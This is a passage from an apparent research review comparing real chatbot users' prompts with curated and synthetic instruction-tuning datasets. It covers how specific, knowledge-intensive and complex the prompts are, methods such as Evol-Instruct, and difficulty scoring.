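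The kinds of constraint differ too. IFEval uses constraints that a program can verify, such as a word count. Many real constraints, such as a request that an essay concentrate on the costs, are hard for a program to check and need a reader's judgment. The models that Lior and colleagues tested, all released in 2024, had the most trouble with length and did relatively well on focus. Even the strongest missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of the prompts.

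WildIFEval can't show how common constraints are among users, because the researchers chose the 10% cutoff. They also note that some of the prompts with many constraints are attempts to trick a model into writing something it would normally refuse. A long list of demands therefore doesn't always mean the user has exact requirements.

### What users supply as context, and what they leave out

In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) labeled each word in the first messages of WildChat conversations as part of the request, the context, a role for the model to play, or the expression, meaning all-purpose wording such as "could you please". To build their dataset, ReCCRE, they started with 317,373 messages and removed direct questions, spam and anything else that didn't ask for a task, which left 211,414 messages from 18,964 users. A small language model, trained on examples from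 a person and GPT-4o, did most of the labeling. In the last round of checks, it agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of messages.

In one example, a user types "2 page summary:", pastes in a research paper, and adds "no extra words just show the paragraphs". ReCCRE labels the paper as context and the instructions on both sides of it as requests, without distinguishing the action (summarizing) from the constraints (such as the two-page length).

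A few arrangements of these parts recur across very different tasks. Some users send a single bare request or several in a row. Others put a request before or after a pasted text. Some send only a text, often an unfinished piece of writing for the model to continue. More conversational messages introduce the request with a phrase like "Can you help me to". Messages to chatbots contain much less of this all-purpose wording than requests that Wikipedia editors and Stack Exchange users make of one another, and the wording varies less.

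Zhu and colleagues also compared the first and twentieth requests of long-term users, who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. The first were mostly bare requests or simple pairs of them. By the twentieth, users more often combined a request with context, although bare requests were still common. Because the comparison follows the same people, new users joining can't explain the change.

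The researchers interpret this as a move toward greater specificity, but users may instead be bringing different tasks. Someone who tries out a chatbot by asking for a poem may later use it to correct work emails, which requires pasting them in. The pasted email counts as context, even if the user hasn't specified how formal they want to sound.

Users seem to soon stop experimenting with their phrasing. In a follow-up study, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) tracked 7,955 users across 139,535 conversations and found that most settled into their habits within a handful of sessions. Fewer than 10% of the conversations assigned the model a role. Šekrst and Karlić found that users gave more context but named actions less often. These two trends are compatible, because a user who pastes in an essay without instructions supplies more context and leaves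 out the action.

Studies of missing context suggest that the omissions matter more than the missing verbs. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o categorize 3,580 prompts from five datasets that researchers use for testing models. Of these, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena. A prompt could belong to several categories:

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
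| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 19% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 2% |

Prompts that lacked essential information were about ten times as common as prompts with two distinct meanings. Three language models all labeled 1,881 of the prompts (53%) as needing more context, and they generated an average of nine follow-up questions for each. Some questions were about the response, such as its length and level of detail, and others were about the user. For instance, whether coffee is good for you depends partly on whether you have high blood pressure. In a sample of the prompts, people judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important.

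These figures from Malaviya and colleagues show that many prompts in a collection of standard test prompts leave out details. The figures pool five datasets, so they don't show whether real users leave out more than the people who write test prompts.

Users may not notice a gap until they read the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, followed three junior researchers who used a deep research agent, a model that searches for sources and writes a report, for two weeks. They found 203 cases in which one of the three rewrote a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained information that the original lacked:

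- 45% of the 176 had been missing a limit on the scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37% had been missing a precise technical term.
- 33% had been missing a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison.

These shares come from three people and only from questions they chose to rewrite, so they don't show how often users in general leave things out. Extra effort may not prevent one of these omissions, the missing technical term, because a person who doesn't know the term can't include it in the first question and may be asking partly to find it.

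Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered scores significantly in most cases. Removing preferences had a smaller effect, often too small to distinguish from chance, partly because the grading mainly measured coverage of the right content, so a report in the wrong format probably lost few points. The answers to the vaguer questions still cited their sources accurately, but they addressed something other than what the original question had asked.

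### Real and synthetic wording side by side

The most direct comparison of real and synthetic wording comes from a search system. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia with 1,000 that GPT-5.2 wrote from the encyclopedia's articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote the synthetic queries twice, once as keywords and once as natural questions.

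| Queries | Mean words | One word | 16 words or more | Well-formed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7.0 | 8.8% | 6.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2's originals | 21.5 | 0.0% | 67.7% | 65.3% |
| Rewritten as keywords | 6.5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
| Rewritten as questions | 14.4 | 0.0% | 39.4% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.2's queries were three times as long as real ones, even though its instructions included real queries as examples of style. This is partly because the instructions also required each query to make sense by itself and often to take a particular form, such as a comparison. The keyword version comes close to the real average length, but its lengths vary less, with hardly any one-word or long queries.

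The mismatch led to a wrong conclusion about the search system. Based on the synthetic queries, more than 90% of searches seemed to need a language model to expand or rewrite the query first. With real queries, ordinary search found sources for 72.2%, so only 27.8% needed this step. A real user might type just *Menneskets anatomi* ("human anatomy"), which is easy to match with the right article.

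Search queries are only a partial guide to chatbot prompts. People searching an encyclopedia are always trying to find something and have little reason to set a length or tone, so naming the topic may be enough. Chatbot users often want a text that doesn't exist yet and have to say what it should be. Prompts in *Search Arena* are much shorter than those in WildChat, which also suggests that people write differently when they expect a search. The encyclopedia results come from a single site in one language.

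Comparisons of real and simulated chatbot users show a similar pattern, but they conflict on which group writes longer messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared messages from real users with those from language models playing users. The simulated users were wordier, made fewer grammatical errors and disclosed more about themselves, including invented relationships and plans. However, *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that real WildChat messages average 113 words, compared with 68 to 95 for seven kinds of simulated user.

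Pasted text could explain the disagreement. The longest message in a real WildChat conversation averages 252 words, compared with at most 182 for the simulators, so a minority of very long messages may account for much of the difference. Real users could then send more text overall while explaining less in their own words. Neither study separated pasted text from the rest to test this.

### How models fill the gaps

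Omitting a requirement from a prompt does no harm if the model meets it anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviors possible. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only some of the requirements for its task. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time.

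By this standard, the three models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B) guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements on average. They guessed 70.7% of format requirements, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply only in certain cases. For example, a model may open with a summary without being told to, but fail to warn a traveler about the weather. So users can often leave the format to the model, but leaving out a circumstance is more likely to make the response worse.

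Stating every requirement isn't a complete solution either. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, models' success in meeting them fell by as much as 19%. Smaller models such as Llama-3.3-70B had the most difficulty, and newer ones may handle long lists better. But leaving requirements for the model to guess makes a prompt less reliable when developers reuse it with a new version of the model. After such updates, success in meeting a requirement was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% if the requirement was unstated.

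A model could also ask the user what they mean. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", whose answer depends on the film version. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so this figure overstates how well they could tell the two apart. When the task was just to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

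Newer models behave much the same way unless they have instructions to ask. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, paired several models with a simulated user who has a fixed set of preferences and reveals one only when the model asks about it or gets it wrong. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered at once. The results for GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions show what happened when the researchers changed its instructions:

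| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 63.5% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 59.8% |
| Refined using earlier mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 64.7% |

The middle three columns are averages per conversation. Telling the model to ask questions prevented most of the wrong assumptions, but the model then repeated itself and asked about things the user didn't care about. The same instruction worked better on requests for charts, where it raised the share of conversations without any of the three problems from 19.9% to 29.6%.

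Models also differ in how much clarification they ask for. In *LHAW* (2026), a test with long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for more than necessary in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that as a conversation goes on, most models become less likely to ask when they should. The deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly showed no sign of noticing the missing information. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

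Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for answers that look helpful and gives them little reason to reveal doubt. Instruction tuning could have a similar effect. If every prompt in a dataset comes with a complete answer, the dataset has no examples of asking the user for missing information.

### Less specific, or specific about different things

None of these studies applied the same measures of action, constraints and context to both a chat log and a curated instruction-tuning dataset, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that users are less specific overall. It fits better with users being specific about different things.

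Someone who writes a prompt for a dataset has to make it self-contained, because the person or model that writes the response sees nothing else. This favors complete sentences that state the task. Users can paste in a document without saying what to do with it. The constraints they do state often concern content, and they may mention their own circumstances only after an answer misses the point.

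Curated prompts can also leave many details open without being underspecified. Alpaca's "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" gives no name, age or relationship, but any pleasant wish will do because no one is waiting to send the card. A real user who types the same sentence has a particular person in mind and may reject a wish that suits a child if the card is for a grandmother.

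Dutta and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of a user's preferences, which covers only what that user cares about. Any reasonable assumption is acceptable for the rest. By that definition, the same prompt can be fully specified in Alpaca and underspecified in WildChat, and an annotator who reads only the first message can't tell the two cases apart. The user's next message may reveal the difference, as it did when the three researchers rewrote their questions.

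## Domain knowledge: what users ask about and how much expertise it takes

Health questions from chatbot users differ in how much expertise they take to answer. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a study of health conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, includes two examples. One user asks "What is a vasectomy?", and the answer is in any encyclopedia. Another asks how to lower a value in a lab report, and mentions only later that a clinician called the result genetic and said nothing could be done about it. A good answer to the second question depends on the test, the patient's history and whether the clinician's explanation fits.

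The two prompts share a topic. They differ in task type (what the user wants done) and in the expertise a good answer takes. Two invented prompts, added to the pair below, show that none of the three properties determines the others:

| Prompt | Topic | Task type | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is a vasectomy?" | medicine | factual question | an encyclopedia entry |
| How to lower one patient's lab value | medicine | advice | clinical training and the patient's history |
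| Put a hospital letter into plain English | medicine | rewriting | enough medicine to keep the meaning |
| A competition problem about prime numbers | mathematics | problem-solving | school mathematics, used cleverly |

Nearly all published figures cover topic or task type, not how much expertise a prompt requires. Arena-Hard's "domain knowledge" criterion doesn't measure this either, since both of the real medical prompts would meet it as Li and colleagues worded it for the Hard Prompts category.

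A short, simple prompt can also take more expertise to answer than it seems to. Paruchuri and colleagues collected 11,000 English conversations in which people wanted health information, leaving out essays, fiction and quiz questions. The 25,000 user messages average 24 tokens, and most request information, often about treatments or lifestyle. But in about 23% of the messages about treatment, the user asks a leading question, such as whether a particular drug will work for their condition. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions. One judged the treatment inappropriate in 26 of them and the other in 28, and 18 questions were on both lists. Some users, for instance, asked what dose of a herb to take when the herb wasn't an accepted treatment.

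A model could answer the question about the dose fluently without noticing the problem, and an annotator without medical training could easily label the prompt as simple. Expert labels would be better but still noisy. Going by the published counts, the two clinicians disagreed on 18 of the 75 questions.

### Chatbot users and academic datasets

Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, made the first large comparison of what users ask for with what researchers had built datasets for. For each of 94,145 ShareGPT samples, GPT-4 named the topic, summarized the request in a sentence, and then named the task. Without a fixed list to choose from, it produced 13,783 task names and 8,392 topic names, which the researchers merged into groups. Three graduate students checked 100 samples and found no task label that was entirely wrong, although some were only partly right.

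The researchers compared user prompts with 2,911 English text datasets that developers had shared on Hugging Face. They took the task types from the datasets' descriptions and had GPT label the topics of ten samples from each dataset.

Question answering and text classification accounted for more than two thirds of these datasets, and over 80% drew their text from Wikipedia or news. ShareGPT's users mostly wanted the model to write something new. Help with writing made up 21.3% of their requests and help with code 19.9%. About a quarter of the samples were about technology, and another quarter were about education, business or language.

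The less common tasks are further from the academic ones:

| Task | Share of ShareGPT samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | how Robert Frost uses metaphor in a poem |
| Evaluation | 4% | scoring a résumé against a list of rules |
| Discussion | 3.8% | whether to support local or overseas charities |
| Advice | 3% | living with a hostile father |
| Planning | 2.7% | driving an electric car from London to Nice, at most five hours a day |
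| Design | 2.5% | logo ideas for a company |

Few of these examples need a specialist. Planning the route takes knowledge of geography and charging stations, and some care with dates. Ouyang and colleagues contrast the advice requests with the consultation programs of the 1970s, which answered narrow technical questions, such as whether a bacterium was rod-shaped or round. ShareGPT users more often asked about relationships and careers. These requests were broader than those in earlier research but required less specialist knowledge.

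Most of the Hugging Face datasets in the comparison existed to train or test a model on a single task, such as answering questions about a passage. The mismatch therefore applies to FLAN, which Google assembled from such datasets, but not to Alpaca or Dolly, whose prompts include birthday wishes and brainstorming. OpenAI had already noticed something similar among the customers whose prompts it used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model.

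The two figures also count different things. Each dataset counts once, whether it has a thousand records or a million. The ShareGPT figure counts pieces of conversations, because the researchers split 51,000 conversations to fit GPT-4's input limit, so a long coding session counts several times. "Two thirds of datasets" and "a fifth of requests" are both useful, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

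### Shares of topics and tasks

The topics differ in the other two large logs. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues sorted the user messages from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by meaning, then had GPT-4 summarize each group. Five groups concern coding and software, and three contain unsafe material. The rest include general knowledge, business questions and writing help. The researchers had first dropped messages under 32 characters or over 1,536, which excluded very short questions and most pasted documents.

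In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) used a small classifier to label the first messages in a sample of 1,000 conversations. Writing help, including creative writing, made up 61.9%, followed by analysis and explanations of decisions at 13.6%, coding at 6.7%, factual information at 6.3% and mathematical reasoning at 6.1%. The writing category is so broad that it gives almost no information about expertise, since it would include both a birthday poem and a rewritten grant application in immunology.

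In Databricks' own task categories for Dolly, three kinds of question answering make up 51% of the prompts, classification 14%, brainstorming 12%, information extraction 10%, summarization 8% and creative writing 5%. Code and mathematics have no category. For the summaries, extraction tasks and questions about a passage, which make up about 30% of the dataset, the prompt contains most of the knowledge needed for the answer.

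Stanford charted the most common main verbs in Alpaca's instructions along with their objects, such as "write" and "story". Such a chart shows the action but not the topic, so "explain" and "concept" could come from a prompt about evaporation or quantum field theory.

Newer curated datasets are usually mixtures of many sources. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to label two of them: Tulu 3, with 940,000 prompt-response pairs, and SmolTalk, with 1.1 million, which was built for small conversational models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, lists the sources of an even larger mixture for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

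| Dataset | Coding | Mathematics | Writing and related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (log) | 19.9% | not given | 21.3% |
| WildChat (log) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 61.9% |
| Dolly | no category | no category | 5% creative writing |
| Tulu 3 | 15% | 36% | about 10%, with brainstorming and advice |
| SmolTalk | 13% | 23% | about 30%, with brainstorming and advice |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B model | 30% | 42%, with some science | not given |

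These figures come from different annotators using different categories, so small gaps mean little. Among the user logs, ShareGPT has three times WildChat's share of coding prompts, and the curated mixtures Tulu 3 and SmolTalk both fall between them. Whether curated data contains too much code therefore depends on which users a developer wants to serve.

The gap in mathematics is harder to dismiss. Mathematics makes up almost four times as large a share of SmolTalk as of WildChat, and six times as large a share of Tulu 3. *OpenDataArena* finds the same emphasis across 120 post-training datasets, with mathematics at 34.3%, code at 30.6%, general conversation at 20.8% and science at 14.4%. The mix was fairly balanced in early 2023. The share of code then rose sharply, followed in 2024 by that of mathematics, which peaked at 46.2% of new releases in the second quarter.

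User prompts didn't clearly shift the same way. LMArena (2025), formerly Chatbot Arena, compared prompts from before and after it introduced a new website in May 2025. Coding prompts had become more common, and mathematics and creative writing prompts less common. LMArena had also changed the model that labels the prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

### How many prompts are behind the shares

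The Olmo 3 figures count prompt-response pairs, and many pairs share a prompt. In four of the mathematics, science and coding sources, the developers repeated prompts with different responses, generally up to 16 times. If every prompt in those four sources appeared exactly 16 times, the 2.27 million pairs would contain about 950,000 distinct prompts. Mathematics, science and code would then make up about 32% of the prompts, compared with 72% of the pairs. WildChat's share would rise from 3.7% to almost 9%.

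The model trains on every pair, so the larger share better describes how much of its training is technical. The number of distinct prompts is a better measure of the range of situations in the training data, and by that count real users contribute more than the headline figure indicates.

WildChat plays a larger part in preference training, which comes between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In this stage, Olmo 3 Think learns to favor one of two responses to the same prompt. WildChat supplies 40,701 of the 200,000 prompts, more than any other source. Someone who looked only at the instruction-tuning mixture would therefore underestimate how much of the training starts from real requests.

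The developers don't present the Think mixture as a model of everyday use. Citing an OpenAI study of ChatGPT, they say people mostly want advice and information, which may not need long reasoning. They trained a separate Instruct version on different data for such requests.

### Technical skill and specialist knowledge

Today's mixtures probably demand more technical skill than typical user prompts. It is less clear that they demand more specialist knowledge, because the usual labels don't separate technical skill from specialist knowledge.

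Llama-3.3-70B rated half of the prompts in Tulu 3 as hard and another 8% as very hard. Under this scheme, a prompt is hard if it involves complex reasoning or specialized knowledge. A competition problem can qualify through reasoning alone, even if a good school student knows every fact in it. A question about how two heart drugs interact might require a cardiologist's knowledge but only one step of reasoning.

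The origins of the data suggest that much of the difficulty is of the first kind. *OpenDataArena* traced the sources of popular datasets and found that GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, was central to the mathematics datasets and even to the general-purpose ones, which drew on it more often than on Wikipedia and its sister projects. GSM8K is good practice in keeping track of several quantities, but its prompts require little knowledge beyond arithmetic.

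*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers had one model, Qwen-2.5-32B, rate the difficulty of 1,500 prompts from each of four datasets: Alpaca, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the synthetic dataset Magpie and their own synthetic dataset. Their dataset had the highest average difficulty and more of the hardest prompts. This supports the view that a curated dataset can be more demanding than a log of user prompts, although the researchers chose rare and difficult prompts to start from and then made them harder. The difficulty ratings also don't separate knowledge from reasoning.

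Some users do ask expert questions, but averages hide this. In November 2025, LMArena began to rank models separately on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking that December, at 1460 and 1465 points. On the expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-ranked model should win about 65% of direct comparisons with a 105-point gap, and about half with a five-point gap. The general ranking hid a difference that mattered to experts, though LMArena selects the expert prompts for difficulty as well as expertise, so the gap may reflect either.

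### Where coverage is thin

A large share of a mixture can come from one field and still lack the prompts that people in that field would write. In coding, for example, *OpenDataArena* found that its datasets come largely from programming competitions, where the problem is self-contained and a program can test the answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that users also wanted existing code simplified, or advice on how to structure a program. The person who couldn't get a home server to send email through a second connection needed someone who knew networks, and practice with competition algorithms wouldn't have helped much.

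Science data is growing faster than the supply of original material. The science share of new datasets rose from 6.2% to 21.6% by mid-2025, but *OpenDataArena* traced ten leading science datasets to their sources and found that many of those sources were in mathematics. Mathematics is useful in physics, but it gives a model little practice in tasks such as judging whether a cell culture is contaminated.

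Medicine, law and business are harder to assess. None has its own source in the Olmo 3 Think mixture, but the mixture lists prompts by source, not by subject, and some WildChat prompts are certainly about health or work. Du and colleagues say that many instruction datasets still underrepresent specialized fields, but they don't say which fields are most underrepresented.

The imbalance exists partly because mathematics and code are easier to check. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers ran much of the code against test cases and used programs to verify responses to prompts with explicit constraints. They used another model, DeepSeek R1, to answer the WildChat prompts. The filters they describe for those answers remove problems such as incomplete reasoning, repetition and mentions of other developers, but would not catch a well-written but wrong explanation of a patient's lab results.

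## Complexity: how demanding the prompts are

A prompt can demand a lot from a model even if it needs no specialist knowledge. Complexity is the number of parts, conditions and reasoning steps in a task, while difficulty is how likely a given model is to fail at it. Two invented prompts show how far apart they can be:

| Prompt | Complexity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Who was the mayor of Ludlow in 1911?" | one question, no conditions | high for a model that answers from memory, lower for one that can search the web |
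| An invitation to a barbecue that gives the date, time and address, explains the parking, asks about allergies, welcomes dogs, says what happens if it rains, and stays under 120 words | eight conditions | low for any current chatbot |

A prompt becomes less difficult as models improve, even though its complexity stays the same. *WizardLM* (2023), which introduced a method for making prompts more complex, includes the test prompt "you must write a simple version control system, using c++". Version control software stores earlier versions of files so that programmers can go back to them. The prompt had a difficulty of 10 out of 10, probably because models handled it badly. Alpaca's model replied that it couldn't write code. ChatGPT wrote a program that recorded file names and a message for each change but never saved the files' contents, so it couldn't restore anything. Current models can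 write a working program.

This prompt also shows that complexity can be hard to see in the text. It contains almost no conditions, but a working program needs several parts, which the programmer has to think of.

### Scores that mix complexity and difficulty

Researchers often combine the two properties. In *WizardLM*, ChatGPT gives each prompt a single score from 1 to 10 for "difficulty and complexity". *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) bases its complexity scale on depth of knowledge and reasoning. Tasks that need expert understanding get the top scores, and common-sense topics get the bottom ones. The barbecue invitation would score 1 or 2 on this scale despite its eight conditions.

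Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, measured difficulty more directly. They tested 18 models on 20,000 prompts and trained another model to predict how badly an average model would do on a given prompt. They also found that the Deita project's complexity scorer strongly tends to rate long text higher, so a simple task with a lot of pasted text could get a high score.

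Mirza and colleagues' scorer is less suitable for comparing datasets, because they subtracted each model's average result on a dataset from its result on each prompt in that dataset. Suppose a model averages 0.9 on an easy dataset and 0.3 on a hard one. If it scores 0.7 on a prompt from the easy dataset and 0.1 on a prompt from the hard one, both results are 0.2 below average, so the scorer learns to treat the two prompts as equally difficult.

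Even when a model is graded as failing, the reason may have little to do with the task. On some of the test data, GPT-4o did worse than small open models because it gave correct answers in a format that the grading program didn't recognize.

### Hardness scores for real and synthetic prompts

Most published figures on how demanding real prompts are use the hardness score, which is the number of the seven Arena-Hard criteria that a prompt meets. Li, Chiang and Dunlap found that about 20% of Chatbot Arena prompts scored 6 or 7. Complexity and problem-solving were among the rarer criteria, while specificity, domain knowledge and real-world application were the most common.

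Repeated greetings explain little of the low share of hard prompts. Many first-time visitors typed something like "hello", so the researchers limited the thousand or so most common prompts to 25 copies each, which removed about 8.6% of the votes. Even if none of the removed prompts had scored 6 or more, removing them would have raised the share of hard prompts only from 20% to about 22%.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, used the same annotator, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and almost the same wording on two other collections. The first was a pool of what they call human instructions, which they needed as examples for generating new prompts, and the second was the resulting synthetic prompts.

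| Collection | Prompts scored | Score of 6 or 7 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | more than 1 million | about 20% | not given |
| "Human" pool, cleaned | 690,000 | not given | 4.2% (about 29,000) |
| Synthetic prompts, unfiltered | not given | 83.7% | 44.9% |

The synthetic prompts were more than ten times as likely as those in the "human" pool to get the full score. But this doesn't show that these synthetic prompts are harder, let alone that synthetic prompts generally are.

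A smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generated each prompt from a web page by coming up with a user who had a reason to ask about the page and writing what that user might ask. Its instructions listed the same seven criteria as the annotator's, in nearly the same words. It also had to work through how the prompt would meet each criterion before writing it, and the examples it was given came from the 29,000 prompts that had scored 7. A high score therefore mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

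It can also do so without producing a sensible task. One published example starts from an advertisement for a home-care company in Connecticut. The synthetic prompt asks how to adapt the company's basic cleaning package to an elderly relative's needs and budget, and requests a cost-benefit analysis. But it doesn't give the prices, the budget or the contents of the package. The advertisement breaks off just before it lists them. The prompt has several parts and a practical purpose, both of which the criteria reward, but a model can't do the analysis without making up the figures.

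The "human" pool also represents real users poorly. It combines chat logs with the curated datasets Dolly, OpenAssistant and UltraChat, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues list UltraChat as synthetic in another table. If they used the version in that table, which has 208,000 conversations, UltraChat made up about a tenth of the 1.92 million they started with and could account for up to 30% of the final pool.

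They then removed non-English prompts and kept one prompt from each group with similar meanings. Removing repeated greetings raises the share of high scores, but removing copies of a long, detailed template lowers it. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. The 4.2% describes the variety of requests in the pool better than what a chatbot typically receives.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues also scored samples of 10,000 prompts from other synthetic datasets, including Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, UltraChat and two newer ones, OpenHermes and GenQA. They published these results only as plots, but report that their own prompts were concentrated at noticeably higher scores. So the high scores reflect their method more than the use of a language model.

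### Easy and hard synthetic prompts

Other synthetic datasets vary just as widely. For *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote prompts while playing specialists in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. GPT-4o also rated the prompts' difficulty from 1 to 10. They averaged 7.39, compared with 2.65 for the synthetic dataset Magpie-Pro. Without the specialist roles, the average was only 3.11, so GPT-4o wrote fairly easy prompts unless its instructions led it to write harder ones.

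The same is true in programming. In *Infinite-Instruct*, Xing, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the complexity of three synthetic datasets from 1 to 10. OSS-Instruct, a set of prompts that a model wrote around pieces of open-source code, averaged 3.17. The highest-scoring dataset averaged 6.83. To create it, the researchers linked programming tasks and concepts in a graph and had a model write problems that combined them.

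Alpaca and UltraChat are therefore weak evidence about how demanding synthetic prompts can be. Developers can generate harder ones, and the best-known method is to rewrite easy prompts several times.

### How Evol-Instruct makes prompts more complex

Evol-Instruct, the method that *WizardLM* introduced, starts with Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and works as follows:

1. A program chooses one of six rewriting instructions at random for each prompt. Five make the prompt more complex by adding a constraint, deepening or broadening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, asking for more reasoning steps, or adding input such as code or a table. The sixth asks for a new, rarer prompt in the same field, of similar length and difficulty.
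2. ChatGPT carries out the instruction. For the five that add complexity, it must make the prompt "a bit harder" for AI systems while keeping it reasonable for people, usually by adding no more than 10 to 20 words.
3. ChatGPT answers the new prompt.
4. The program rejects failed rewrites. These include prompts that ChatGPT considers equivalent to the original, prompts that copy phrases from the rewriting instruction, and prompts whose answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry".
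5. Successful rewrites go on to the next round. If a rewrite failed, the old prompt goes back into the pool for another attempt.

After four rounds, the researchers had about 250,000 prompts. An invented example shows what two rounds might do:

| Round | Operation | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | "Explain how to boil an egg." |
| 1 | add a constraint | "Explain how to boil an egg at an altitude of 2,500 meters, where water boils at a lower temperature." |
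| 2 | ask for more reasoning steps | The prompt from round 1, followed by "First estimate the boiling point there, then use it to work out how many extra minutes a soft yolk needs." |

The first rewrite adds 13 words and the second adds 20. A standard set of instructions is enough to answer the original prompt. After the second rewrite, the model has to estimate a temperature of about 92°C and work out its effect on the egg, so the prompt is both more complex and more difficult.

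Not every rewrite achieves this. The Deita project used similar operations, and in its birthday-wish example, one round mostly replaced the names of animals with fancier words.

The method also limits how difficult the prompts can become. ChatGPT writes the responses, and the filter removes many of the prompts that it responds to with an apology instead of an answer. The remaining prompts are therefore mostly ones that ChatGPT tried to answer, and the filter would keep a confident wrong answer along with its prompt. The researchers set the word limit deliberately because they believed that too many extremely complex prompts would make the trained model worse at other tasks.

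A fixed set of operations doesn't suit every subject. Asking for a program that uses less memory makes sense for a coding problem but not for a request for advice. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), the rewriting model therefore comes up with the operations itself. It lists ways to make each prompt more complex, plans a rewrite, carries it out and checks the result for anything unreasonable.

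### The complexity users bring

Users' demanding requests are often complex for different reasons. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 tasks selected from WildChat conversations and excludes any that GPT-4-Turbo and two Claude models all rated as easy or very easy. The tasks show what the harder requests in WildChat look like, though they aren't typical of WildChat as a whole.

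Much of the complexity of real users' prompts comes from earlier messages. The user's latest message averages 979 characters, but the full input, including the conversation history, averages 3,402. About 71% of the text therefore comes from earlier in the conversation, where the user may have rejected one approach or changed the goal. AlpacaEval, a test assembled from several existing datasets, has no conversation history, and its prompts average 165 characters.

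Some prompts ask for things that are hard to combine. One WildBench user wants an essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, written in beautiful, poetic language but with a lot of factual and empirical data and references to ancient Indian history. Each requirement is easy to understand, but too many statistics can make the essay less poetic, and the user doesn't say whether the style or the data matters more.

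Pasted material can contradict what the user says about it. In one real prompt that Zhu, Xu and colleagues use as an example, the user is training a robot to find its way through a maze. The user says that the robot's observations consist of 111 numbers, but the pasted error message shows that the program passed 113 numbers to a network built for 111. The user never mentions the two extra numbers, so the model has to detect the discrepancy and search the code for them.

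In the home-server question from Chatbot Arena, the conditions depend on one another. The user wants to run an email server at home, but other mail systems may block its messages unless it has a permanent internet address, which the user's provider won't supply. A mobile connection would come with one but is billed by the megabyte. The user therefore wants email to go through the mobile connection and everything else through the home line. If the mobile connection were free, everything could go through it and most of the problem would disappear.

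The constraints that Evol-Instruct adds are usually easier to separate. We could remove the altitude from the egg prompt and still have a sensible question about cooking times. The egg prompt and the server question might look similar if we only counted their conditions, but answering the server question requires understanding why the user included each one.

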